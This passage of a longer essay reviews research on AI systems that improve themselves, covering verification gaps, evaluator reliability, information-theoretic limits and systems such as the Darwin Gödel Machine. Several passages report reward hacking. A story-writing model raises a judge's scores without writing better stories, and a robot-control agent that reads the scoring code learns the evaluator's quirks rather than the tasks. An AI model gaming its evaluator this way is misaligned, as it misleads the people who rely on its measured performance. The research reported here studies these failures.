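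Yudkowsky expressed an intuition similar to Mahoney's in *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He wrote that "it's hard to distinguish the grades above your own", and wondered whether the best physicist in ancient Greece could have visualised Newton. That physicist probably couldn't have, but could still have tested Newton's theory by checking whether an eclipse came on the day it predicted.

All of these checks require the successor to do something first, so they fit the middle claim. They also measure only the skill that the parent tests. A program could be brilliant at factoring and useless at everything else, including improving itself. The parent could also test self-improvement, for example by asking the successor for faster sorting routines and timing them. But much of what people mean by intelligence, such as choosing a good research project or giving sound advice, has no check as easy as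 multiplication.

### Judging answers and producing them

Language models make it possible to measure how far judging and solving come apart. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models from several families write 128 answers to each question and then score those answers themselves. The researchers kept the answers with high scores and measured how much the accuracy rose:

generation-verification gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers

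If 40 percent of all the answers are right and 46 percent of the kept ones are right, the gap is 6 percentage points. A positive gap means the model can pick out answers better than the ones it typically produces.

Most medium and large models had a positive gap on school-level maths problems, but the smallest models had little or none. Song and colleagues also tested models on small sudoku puzzles with four rows and four columns, where checking a solution only means confirming that each row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 percent of them, and keeping the answers it rated highly raised this by 17 percentage points, roughly tripling its accuracy. Three smaller models in the same family gained essentially nothing, even though a few lines of code could have checked every answer perfectly. A problem that is easy to check in principle can therefore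 still be too hard for a particular model to check.

On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model in that family. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking its answer adds nothing. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. The gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers changed the facts, the models gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones. A model like this, used as a judge, might approve a successor that had never learned about the change.

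Experiments in which one model judges another give Mahoney's argument some support. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew as the judge got stronger and shrank as the model it was judging got stronger. A weak judge didn't always help a strong model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o as the judge, the benefit peaked for models of weak to medium ability. Part of this decline is unavoidable, since a model that is already right 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. But Song and colleagues think a stronger model's errors are also harder to detect, which is a real problem for a parent whose successors keep getting better.

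The advantage of judging persists on difficult material, though. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to very hard maths problems and then checked their own steps. Human annotators marked both the steps and the checks. The models judged steps correctly more often than they produced correct ones. If they had approved everything, the two rates would have been equal, so they must have been catching some of their own mistakes.

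A parent model can be a useful judge even in fiction, where there are no right answers to check. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write stories, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The judge compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and the researchers introduced a new criterion every 100 training steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 percent of the time. The original model had therefore guided the training of a better writer than itself, although people had to confirm the improvement.

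The results depended heavily on how the judge was used. When Motwani and colleagues instead gave it a fixed list of criteria and asked for an overall score, the model learned to get higher scores without writing better stories. The scores rose steadily during training, but the quality of the stories soon stopped improving.

### When a test stops separating candidates

In Mahoney's last model on SL4, agents invent their own easily checked problems, such as finding *x* when A + *x* = B, and a parent and its altered copy compete to the death. He thought this would fail because the copy is less intelligent than its parent on average, and the contest isn't accurate enough to compensate.

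Even an accurate test can approve mostly unhelpful changes when helpful ones are rare. Suppose one random change in 1,000 helps, and a test approves 95 percent of the helpful changes and 5 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 changes, it will approve about one helpful change and 50 unhelpful ones, so about 98 percent of the approved changes will be unhelpful. Directed variation makes the same test much more useful. If half of the proposed changes help, 95 percent of the approved ones will be helpful.

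A system could also test each change several times. If the errors were independent, about 99 percent of the random changes that passed four tests would be good. But an evaluator may make the same mistake every time. For *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), Wang and Qi had a language model judge 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks, and compared its verdicts mainly with those of a program that checked the resulting database. The model wrongly approved four attempts, all at the same task. Combining different evaluators can work better than repeating one. Song and colleagues generally got a larger gap when they kept only answers that had passed several kinds of check. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that combining weak judges let smaller models match larger ones.

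Small improvements are hard to detect even with a fair test. If a successor wins 51 percent of decisive chess games, a 51 to 49 result after 100 games could easily be luck. After 10,000 games, it should have about 5,100 wins, which is 100 more than an equal player would expect, or twice the typical random variation. Long before anyone solves a game completely, the contests may become too close to be worth running.

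A better judge also makes no difference if all the candidates are equally good. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose a judge chooses between pairs of answers, and in a fraction *q* of the pairs one answer is adequate and the other isn't. If a new judge picks the adequate answer in a larger share of those pairs, then:

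gain in adequate answers = *q* × (new judge's share − old judge's share)

Raising the share from 60 to 80 percent gains 8 points when *q* is 40 percent, but only 1 point when *q* is 5 percent. Wang and Qi saw this effect when they deliberately corrupted a reliable evaluator. Using a worthless evaluator to choose among eight changes lowered performance by about 6.7 points, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The candidates were so similar that even a perfect choice would have been only 6.9 points better than the average candidate.

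### An evaluator that improves with the agent

Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine choose between versions of themselves using fixed benchmarks. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried letting the evaluator improve as well. They report that searches with a fixed evaluation eventually stalled because every candidate looked about the same.

Their system keeps a growing collection of programs. Each contains an agent that does a task, such as writing code, an evaluator that can judge such work, and another agent that edits the program to make new versions. The search runs in phases:

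1. During a phase, one frozen evaluator scores the work of all the agents, so the standard stays the same.
2. At the end of the phase, new evaluators compete with the frozen one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. A new evaluator takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

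The last step mattered, because a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the candidates when the researchers kept the old scores.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best coder from this search passed 82.1 percent of tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0 percent for the best coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. Both searches also ran the benchmark's own tests, so the evolving evaluator, which reviewed the code, supplemented a reliable signal. Of the edits that the system accepted, 83 percent changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared. This suggests that doing a task and judging it draw on some of the same abilities, as Mahoney's argument assumes, but it doesn't show that they are the same ability.

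The results for writing scientific papers are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of the best new writer's papers, compared with 21.8 percent for the fixed-evaluator search. But one reviewer accepted only 5 percent of the new writer's papers and another accepted 86 percent. No humans reviewed the papers. The new writer did better with all four reviewers, which is encouraging, but they disagreed so much that it isn't clear how good the papers are.

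On Olympiad proofs, the new system's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed prover. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the hand-designed prover got full marks more often.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias in favour of AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In their own system, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions on human papers 80 percent of the time. Similar rates are fair only if the papers are similarly good, which nobody had established.

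The known answers prevent the standard from drifting, but as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, they also tie the evaluator to whatever those answers can measure. The searches were fairly short, and the University of Cambridge's announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, describes the work as preliminary. Another system benefited less from an evolving evaluator. *Verify by Doing* (2026) reports that freezing the evaluator lowered the average score on one benchmark by 1.6 points, while preventing it from making new inspections of the agent's work lowered the score by 2.7, so collecting more evidence was at least as useful as improving the evaluator's instructions.

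### Good and bad evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a system can trust them. Across the papers they surveyed, self-improvement was strongest where the evaluators were most reliable:

| Evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers | Apply only where people can state exactly what counts as correct |
| Running the result, as in software tests | A program can pass every test and still be wrong |
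| Learned judges, including language models | Limited by the judge's own ability, and open to manipulation |
| Self-assessment, such as a model's confidence | Tends to reward confident mistakes |

Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It doesn't prove that better evaluators cause more improvement, because the tasks with reliable checks, mostly maths and programming, may be easier for AI systems to improve at for other reasons. The ranking also takes the goal as given. A system with a perfect proof checker could spend years proving theorems nobody needs. Judgements about which research is worth doing are much harder to check, and in one study Chen and colleagues cite, twelve leading models were too optimistic about the soundness of 1,099 research proposals.

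The importance of evaluators does not favour trial and error over design, because design also depends on them unless the designer can prove that a change will help. An engineer who works out why a design failed has to know that it failed, and a bad evaluator can mislead her about that. Wang and Qi found such an evaluator in their own company's software, a language model meant to give low scores to sets of training data in which a few examples dominated. In its normal configuration, it gave a score of exactly 0.25 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the data were, and never reported an error. That score could not have guided either random changes or careful redesign towards more balanced data.

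A flawed evaluator can even do more harm to a system that understands it. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that writes programs to control simulated robots. After each of five rounds, a second agent examined what had happened and revised the first agent's library of skills and notes. These revisions were directed variation, since the second agent had reasons for them. The second agent could read the code that determined whether the robot had succeeded in one version of the experiment, but learned only whether each attempt had succeeded in the other.

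On 16 of the tasks, the code didn't match the instructions. In one, the robot had to press a blue button exactly twice, which the instructions never mentioned. The agent that could read the code succeeded on 51.6 percent of attempts at these tasks, and the agent that couldn't succeeded on 27.8 percent. When the researchers judged the same attempts by criteria that matched the instructions, the rates were 45.0 percent for the agent that could read the code and 47.2 percent for the other. The first agent had learned about the evaluator's peculiarities from the code, rather than about the tasks. On nine other tasks, where the original code already matched the instructions, both agents succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

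## Whether new information must come from outside, and through selection

An evaluator gives a system information that the system didn't have. Several recent papers argue that self-improvement depends on such outside information, because a closed loop, which receives nothing from outside after it starts, can never learn anything new about the world. Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, whereas Mahoney's used Kolmogorov complexity.

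In the earlier coin-toss example, the observer who was right three times in four had a note that shared about 0.19 bits of information with the toss. If a friend who saw nothing copies the note and miscopies it one time in ten, his copy is right 70 percent of the time and shares only about 0.12 bits. Even with years of study or a supercomputer, he could not produce anything from the original note that shared more than about 0.19 bits with the toss.

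In general, let X be a fact, Y some data about it, and Z anything made from Y without further access to X. The theorem states that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof adds up what Y and Z together reveal about X, in two different orders:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

By the chain rule, I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known, which is zero because Z came from Y alone. Since I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y).

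### A model that trains on its own outputs

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) apply the theorem to language models. Let X be a fact about the outside world and Pₜ the model after t rounds of training. In each round, the model writes training data Qₜ, and training on it turns Pₜ into Pₜ₊₁.

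1. Qₜ depends only on Pₜ and random noise, so Pₜ and Qₜ together contain no more information about X than Pₜ alone.
2. Pₜ₊₁ depends only on Pₜ, Qₜ and more noise, so it contains no more information about X than they do.
3. Therefore I(X;Pₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Pₜ).

The same holds in every round, so the model can never contain more information about X than it did at the start.

The most important assumption is that no external signal enters. That excludes new data, measurements, answer keys, and people who adjust the training after seeing the results. The noise must be unrelated to X, and the training program must not contain facts about X that the model lacks. The inequality concerns averages, so a model that changes at random might happen to get a fact right, but its answer would be no more reliable than before.

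Finally, X has to be uncertain. The millionth digit of π has only one possible value, so its mutual information with anything else is zero. The inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which places no limit on a program that calculates the digit. The same is true of mathematical proofs and the best move in a chess position. A closed loop can't find out whether an untested drug works unless the answer follows from information it already has, but the inequality allows it to discover a faster Fourier transform.

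### What happened over fifteen rounds

Wang and colleagues studied a method called R-Zero, which uses two copies of a language model. One makes up maths problems and the other tries to solve them. In the usual version, the solver answers each problem several times and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner earns the most reward when about half the solver's answers to a problem match the most common one.

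Wang and colleagues report running R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, with the MATH dataset of competition problems. Accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 and fell to 28.9 percent by round 15. They date the decline from round 9, although their figures show accuracy already down to 38.3 percent in round 8.

They also measured how much new material each round's text contained. They trained a much smaller language model on the previous round's text and checked how well it predicted the new text:

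new information = average surprise at the new text − average surprise at the previous text

Here "surprise" is the negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gave to each word fragment. The measure reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, and then stayed close to zero. In all six monitored methods, it fell below a warning level one to four rounds before the peak.

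This is only loosely connected to the data processing inequality, though it looks like an example of it. The measure compares one round's text with another's, so a round of random letters would score very highly without containing any information about maths. The run also wasn't a closed loop, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the known answer. It may not have been standard R-Zero either, since the same figures appear later in the paper as "vanilla", next to a separate R-Zero run that peaked at 48.7 percent in round 9 and ended at 44.3 percent.

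The inequality also doesn't predict that accuracy will rise and then fall. It only rules out an increase in information, so a model that never changed would satisfy it too. A more direct explanation for the fall is that the model practised an ever narrower set of solutions. Given eight attempts at each of 500 problems, it found an average of 2.64 different correct solutions per problem in round 4, but only 1.41 in round 15.

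Li and colleagues describe a more nearly closed loop. They had a language model guess what criteria a reply should meet, such as being concise, and then judge whether the reply met them. They repeatedly trained this judge on its own earlier verdicts, without giving it the true criteria. The judge accepted fewer of the same replies in each round, until it rejected nearly all of them, although its criticisms looked reasonable at every stage.

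Li and colleagues say the inequality predicts this, but the inequality would equally have allowed the judge to become too lenient. It does explain why nothing inside the loop could be relied on to correct the drift. They recommend an evaluator that doesn't change along with the model. A frozen copy of the original model would meet that requirement. It could restore information that later versions had lost, but it couldn't supply any that the original lacked.

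### Having information and being able to use it

Wang and colleagues' own training method, a nearly closed loop, raised the model's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 53.6. It uses the solver's most common answers instead of an answer key, gives more weight to unfamiliar text, and stops when the measure of new information has stayed low for two rounds. Adding outside problems without their solutions raised the score by only another 2.1 points.

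Majority voting helps explain how this is possible. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and spreads its other attempts over many different wrong answers. Over many attempts, the most common answer will almost certainly be right. Training the model on that answer can make it answer correctly every time. The information was already in the model's outputs, but a single attempt was usually wrong.

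Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make this distinction precise. The data processing inequality limits how much information a system contains, but it doesn't determine how much of that information the system can use with limited time and memory. Their example is a list of n digits that are all 0 except for a single 1, which is equally likely to be anywhere. The list determines the position of the 1 completely. A system that has time to inspect only b of the digits learns, on average,

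log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits

about where it is. For a list of 1,024 digits, that is about 0.01 bits after one digit, 5.5 bits after 512, and the full 10 bits after all of them. The list is the same throughout, and only the amount of work changes. In the earlier factoring example, the number 1,022,117 likewise determined its factors, but the parent couldn't find them by trying divisors up to 1,000.

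Zenil and colleagues also ran an experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a sequence of binary digits. A search through 11,250 possible rules had to predict the next 64 digits from the first 16. It averaged the predictions of all the rules that fitted the first 16 and got 74.8 percent right. A small neural network trained on the same 16 digits got 54.4 percent, barely better than guessing. The search did better when it had the resources to consider longer rules, even with no more digits. The comparison with the network isn't quite fair, because the search started with a list of possible rules that included the right one, and the network had no such list.

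### What a closed loop still can't do

Despite this reply, Zenil and colleagues conclude that language models can't bring about an intelligence explosion just by generating text and training on it. If the training objective is to imitate the model's own output, the best successor is an exact copy. The successor will usually be slightly worse, because it learns from a limited sample. They show this with a simple model that draws N samples in each round and uses their frequencies as the next round's probabilities. Diversity, meaning the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls each round by a fraction 1/N of its current value, on average. With 100 samples per round, about 37 percent of the diversity is left after 100 rounds.

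One experiment tested what outside information adds by having a system learn 48 hidden rules over 14 rounds, starting from eight digits. When the system treated its own predictions as new evidence, it ended with 53.8 percent accuracy, about where it began. It reached 99.0 percent when it received one true digit from a random position in each round, and 100 percent when it requested the digit it was most uncertain about. In all three cases its beliefs agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so it couldn't have detected the failure in the first case by checking its own consistency.

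The difference came from at most 14 bits of outside information. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits, more than the first eight digits could provide. Outside data can also make up a shrinking share of training. In another of Zenil and colleagues' models, each round mixes some true data with the system's own. The initial error eventually disappears if the share of true data is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, but half of the error remains if the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on.

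Their conclusion applies to fewer systems than the paper's subtitle suggests. The subtitle describes self-improvement as "not near without symbolic model synthesis". They use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building explicit models, such as programs or equations, and testing them against something that the system's own beliefs don't determine. The rules of a game, a proof checker or a timing measurement can each provide such a test. A neural network that built and tested models this way would count as doing symbolic model synthesis, and they think some recent frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, already do some of it. They say a system would prove them wrong if it only imitated its own output yet kept making discoveries in changing fields, and outside tests confirmed those discoveries.

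### Ways for information to enter

If a system needs facts that it can't work out, they have to come from outside. It doesn't follow that they have to come through selection. Li and colleagues extend the inequality to a loop that receives an external signal S:

I(X;Pₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Pₜ) + I(X;S|Pₜ)

The last term is the information about X that the signal adds to what the model already contains. The paper describes successful training as an "explore-then-select loop", in which random sampling produces varied outputs and the signal determines which to keep. The formula doesn't require this evolution-like process, because the signal S need not be a verdict on anything and could be a thermometer reading or a textbook.

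The amount that a signal can convey depends on how many different messages it could have been. Keeping the best of 1,024 variants conveys at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, because any one of them could have won. Other signals have quite different limits:

| What the system receives | Tests or measurements | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail result | 1 | 1 bit |
| Which of 1,024 variants is best | 1,024 | 10 bits |
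| Which half of 1,024 variants is better | 1,024 | about 1,019 bits |
| A full ranking of 1,024 variants | 1,024 | about 8,770 bits |
| How long each of 500 kinds of instruction takes, to one part in 1,000 | 500 | about 5,000 bits |
| A page of 500 English words, at about one bit per letter | None | about 2,500 bits |

The familiar figure of 10 bits assumes that the system keeps only the winner and discards all other information. Goetz makes this point in a forum comment about evolution. Dividing n organisms into a fitter and a less fit half conveys about n bits, and n/2 contests between pairs convey n/2 bits.

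Choosing the best of 1,024 variants yields about a hundredth of a bit of information per test. A pass-or-fail test yields a full bit only if both results are equally likely. If one variant in 1,000 passes, each test yields about 0.011 bits on average, because failure is almost certain. The programmer who found a slowdown among 1,024 revisions in ten timings got a full bit from each, because she chose each test to halve the remaining possibilities.

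Gradient descent uses the network and the training examples to calculate a slope for every setting in the network. By the data processing inequality, these slopes can't contain more information about the world than the network and examples together, however many slopes there are. The outside information comes from the examples, which someone had to collect, but the network doesn't have to compete with other versions of itself to receive it.

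### How fast natural selection gains information

Estimates for biological evolution vary widely. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky reasons that if parents have sixteen children and only two survive, selection has kept one in eight, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits per generation. He puts the limit for mammals at 1 bit, which corresponds to losing half of the offspring. He relied on a limit that R. P. Worden published in 1995. For any one part of an organism's traits, Worden's limit is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, and Worden argued that sexual reproduction doesn't change this.

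David MacKay reached a very different result a few years later. In his model, each of G genes is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation, but it can gain something like √G bits if parents mix their genes, counting each additional good gene as roughly one bit.

The square root comes from how much organisms in a population vary. If each organism has a million randomly set genes, the number of good genes typically varies by about 500 either way, which is half the square root of a million, so removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 400. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* gives a similar argument and reports that computer simulations agree with it. Yudkowsky later noted on his own post that a simulation had failed to match his limit. MacKay's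 result assumes that every gene contributes to fitness independently, which is unrealistic because the effect of one gene often depends on others.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes, compared with evolution by chance alone. Fixing ten letters of DNA that would otherwise be random, for example, counts as 20 bits. Their limit is

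information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the size of the population and k is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally the members reproduce. It is 1 bit if half of them reproduce equally and the rest don't reproduce at all.

An asexual population of 1,024 in which the better half reproduces can therefore gain at most 1,024 bits per generation. If only the single best member reproduces, C rises to 10 bits and the limit to 10,240. But Hledík and colleagues show that the population then gains only 10 bits. Weak selection can gain up to N bits for each unit of C, while the strongest possible selection gains only one. They say this is why Kimura and Worden, whose calculations left out chance, found much stricter limits.

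A program that keeps only the best variant in each round uses selection very inefficiently. It could learn more from the same tests by keeping many of the better variants and combining their parts, as sexual reproduction does. The variants must also differ in fitness, or the population learns nothing. *Information Geometry (Part 16)* (Baez, 2017) shows that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness.

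### Whether more bits are better

A page of text may convey more bits than a thousand pass-or-fail tests, but most of those bits concern spelling and wording. Li and colleagues argue that leaving out such details is a real advantage of pass-or-fail signals. If a problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, a model that learns to reproduce one of them has to absorb 10 bits that don't affect the quality of its answer. A test that accepts any of the solutions doesn't require the model to learn those bits.

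Receiving relevant information directly can save many trials. In Sunehag's example, a system searches for one correct string of 20 binary digits. If each test shows only whether the whole guess is right, the search takes about 524,000 tests on average. If each test shows how many digits are right, the system can change one digit at a time and find the string in at most 21 tests. A note containing the string provides all 20 bits without any tests.

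The system needs some reason to trust the note. It may have learned from experience which sources are reliable, or its designers may have learned this for it, as the weak claim would suggest. But it doesn't have to repeat that experience for every page it reads.

Using any evidence could be called a form of selection, because evidence rules out hypotheses. In Zenil and colleagues' experiment, each true digit eliminated all the rules that had predicted the opposite. This is selection among rules, but a single digit could eliminate thousands of them at once, and the digit didn't depend on which rules the system was considering. Some measurements don't involve competing hypotheses. For example, a program can time an instruction, record the result and use it in later calculations.

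The need for outside information therefore doesn't support the strong claim. It gives the middle claim some support, because the missing fact may be how well a particular successor works in the real world. If nobody can calculate that from other facts, the system has to run the successor to find out. Even then, it can record much more than a final score. For example, a log of how long each part of the program took might show which part to redesign next.

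## What systems that rewrite their own code do

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat worked on EURISKO, a program that could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. It generated new rules and tested them, but it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

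In recent systems, a language model proposes changes and automated tests score them. Earlier programs often had to search through low-level code or the connection strengths of a neural network. A language model can read a program and a record of what went wrong, then suggest a change in plain English. Ren and colleagues think this greatly reduces the number of changes a system has to consider.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

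The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it accepts test results where the original required a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) built it to improve a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent edits only this code and leaves the language model unchanged.

The first agent could do little more than run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It went into an archive, which grew as the system repeated these steps:

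1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, including the hidden tests and their results. It then proposes one general improvement.
3. **Make the change.** The parent edits a copy of its own code to carry out the proposal. The result is its child.
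4. **Run the benchmark.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the best children get a further 140.
5. **Keep or discard the child.** A child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The first step uses a simple formula. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

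An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the weaker agent. Every agent keeps some chance of selection unless its score is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues ran a system that rewrites its own code for 80 cycles on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. Only about 41 of the 80 new versions (51.3 percent) could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest.

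On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the small set of tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The gain was smaller on the full benchmark probably because the system had chosen the version that scored highest on the small set, and some of that score was luck.

The changes look like a programmer's work. One made the agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only the test files. Another let it view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. Such proposals were reasoned, and the diagnosing model could draw on a full account of the failure, which held far more information than a score.

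The variation was therefore directed, which contradicts the strong claim. But nobody knew whether a change would help until the child had attempted some tasks, as the middle claim describes. The weak claim fits too, because the language models learned to program largely from code that people had written and tested.

### How much of the gain came from selection

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed. In one, only the original agent made edits. In another, the system kept no archive and always edited the newest agent that still worked. A third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a similar rule in an agent called SICA, whose best version so far edits the next.

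| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edit the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive used the same language model and the same kind of diagnosis, but it made almost no progress. It accepted any child that could still edit code, so later changes built on bad ones. Having a reason for each change was not enough for these models.

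Choosing the highest scorer each time recovered much of the gain, but keeping the full archive worked better. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A system that rejected every drop in score would have abandoned that lineage.

Self-modification seems to have helped as well. When the original agent did all the editing, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system, but only 32.5 percent of the agents it produced could edit code, compared with 51.3 percent in the full system. This suggests the improved agents were better at changing themselves, as recursive self-improvement requires.

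The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the runs without self-modification or the archive cost about $10,000 each. Better agents can cost more to run, so some of the extra cost may result from the improvement. But nobody knows what the cheaper versions would have achieved with another $12,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeating the full search only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

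Some of the improvements the search found carried over to other language models, but others apparently suited only one model. The best SWE-bench agent raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0 to 59.5 percent, while the best Polyglot agent raised the same model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

The designers had fixed the benchmark, the way the diagnosing model wrote its proposals, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, so the agents could not change them. The system improved the code that carried out proposals, but people had decided that it would work by selection.

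### Judging an agent by its descendants

A coding agent with a high score isn't necessarily good at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, used completed searches to measure how well an agent's own score predicted the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

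The Huxley-Gödel Machine combines an agent's test results with those of its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its descendants pass 60 of 150, while agent B passes 25 of 50 and its descendants pass 95 of 150. A scores better on its own, but the combined pass rate is 45 percent for A's family and 60 percent for B's. The system is more likely to select B to produce another child. In its own searches, an estimate of this kind correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

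The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, so it can stop testing an agent after a few failures and use the remaining tests on a more promising one. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a fixed batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started at 40 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 task attempts each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent. That two-task difference could easily be chance. The difference in computing time was larger, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5 percent in 347 hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 27.1 percent in 2,385 hours.

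In a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The best agent also outperformed the original on tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, scoring 40.1 percent compared with the original's 34.8.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with perfect information about how well each agent's descendants would do could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under some generous assumptions. For instance, finding proofs must use no resources, and the system must be able to repeat every test under the same conditions. The real system lacks perfect information, so it has to create and test descendants before it can estimate their ancestor's value.

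This illustrates the middle claim more strongly than the original Darwin Gödel Machine does. Running a child once shows how well it writes code, but it takes several more generations of trials to find out whether it is a better starting point for further improvement.

### Editing the procedure that makes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming will get better at improving itself, since both involve writing code. An agent that got better at reviewing scientific papers would not get this benefit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the code that does the task and the code that makes changes into one program that could edit both. The part that made changes started with only the instruction to modify any part of the code.

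The newer system was no improvement over the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, while the older system's rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The newer system did better on other tasks. It reached 71 percent accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted scientific papers, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59 percent, and the difference between that and 71 percent wasn't statistically significant.

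The score of zero makes the starting agent look worse than it was, because the agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Part of the later improvement came from learning to use that format.

Zhang and colleagues tested the change-making code separately in one experiment. They took programs that had improved themselves on paper reviewing and robotics, froze the change-making code so that it couldn't improve further, and had the programs build agents to grade solutions to Olympiad maths problems. In 50 attempts, the evolved code typically produced a grader with 63 percent accuracy, while the original code typically produced one that scored zero.

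Moving only the change-making code to the new task gave almost the same result, 62 percent, while moving only the code that did the old tasks gave 10 percent. The program had therefore become better at making improvements, even on a task it hadn't practised. That meets part of Sunehag's test for recursive self-improvement, but the test also requires the gains to continue.

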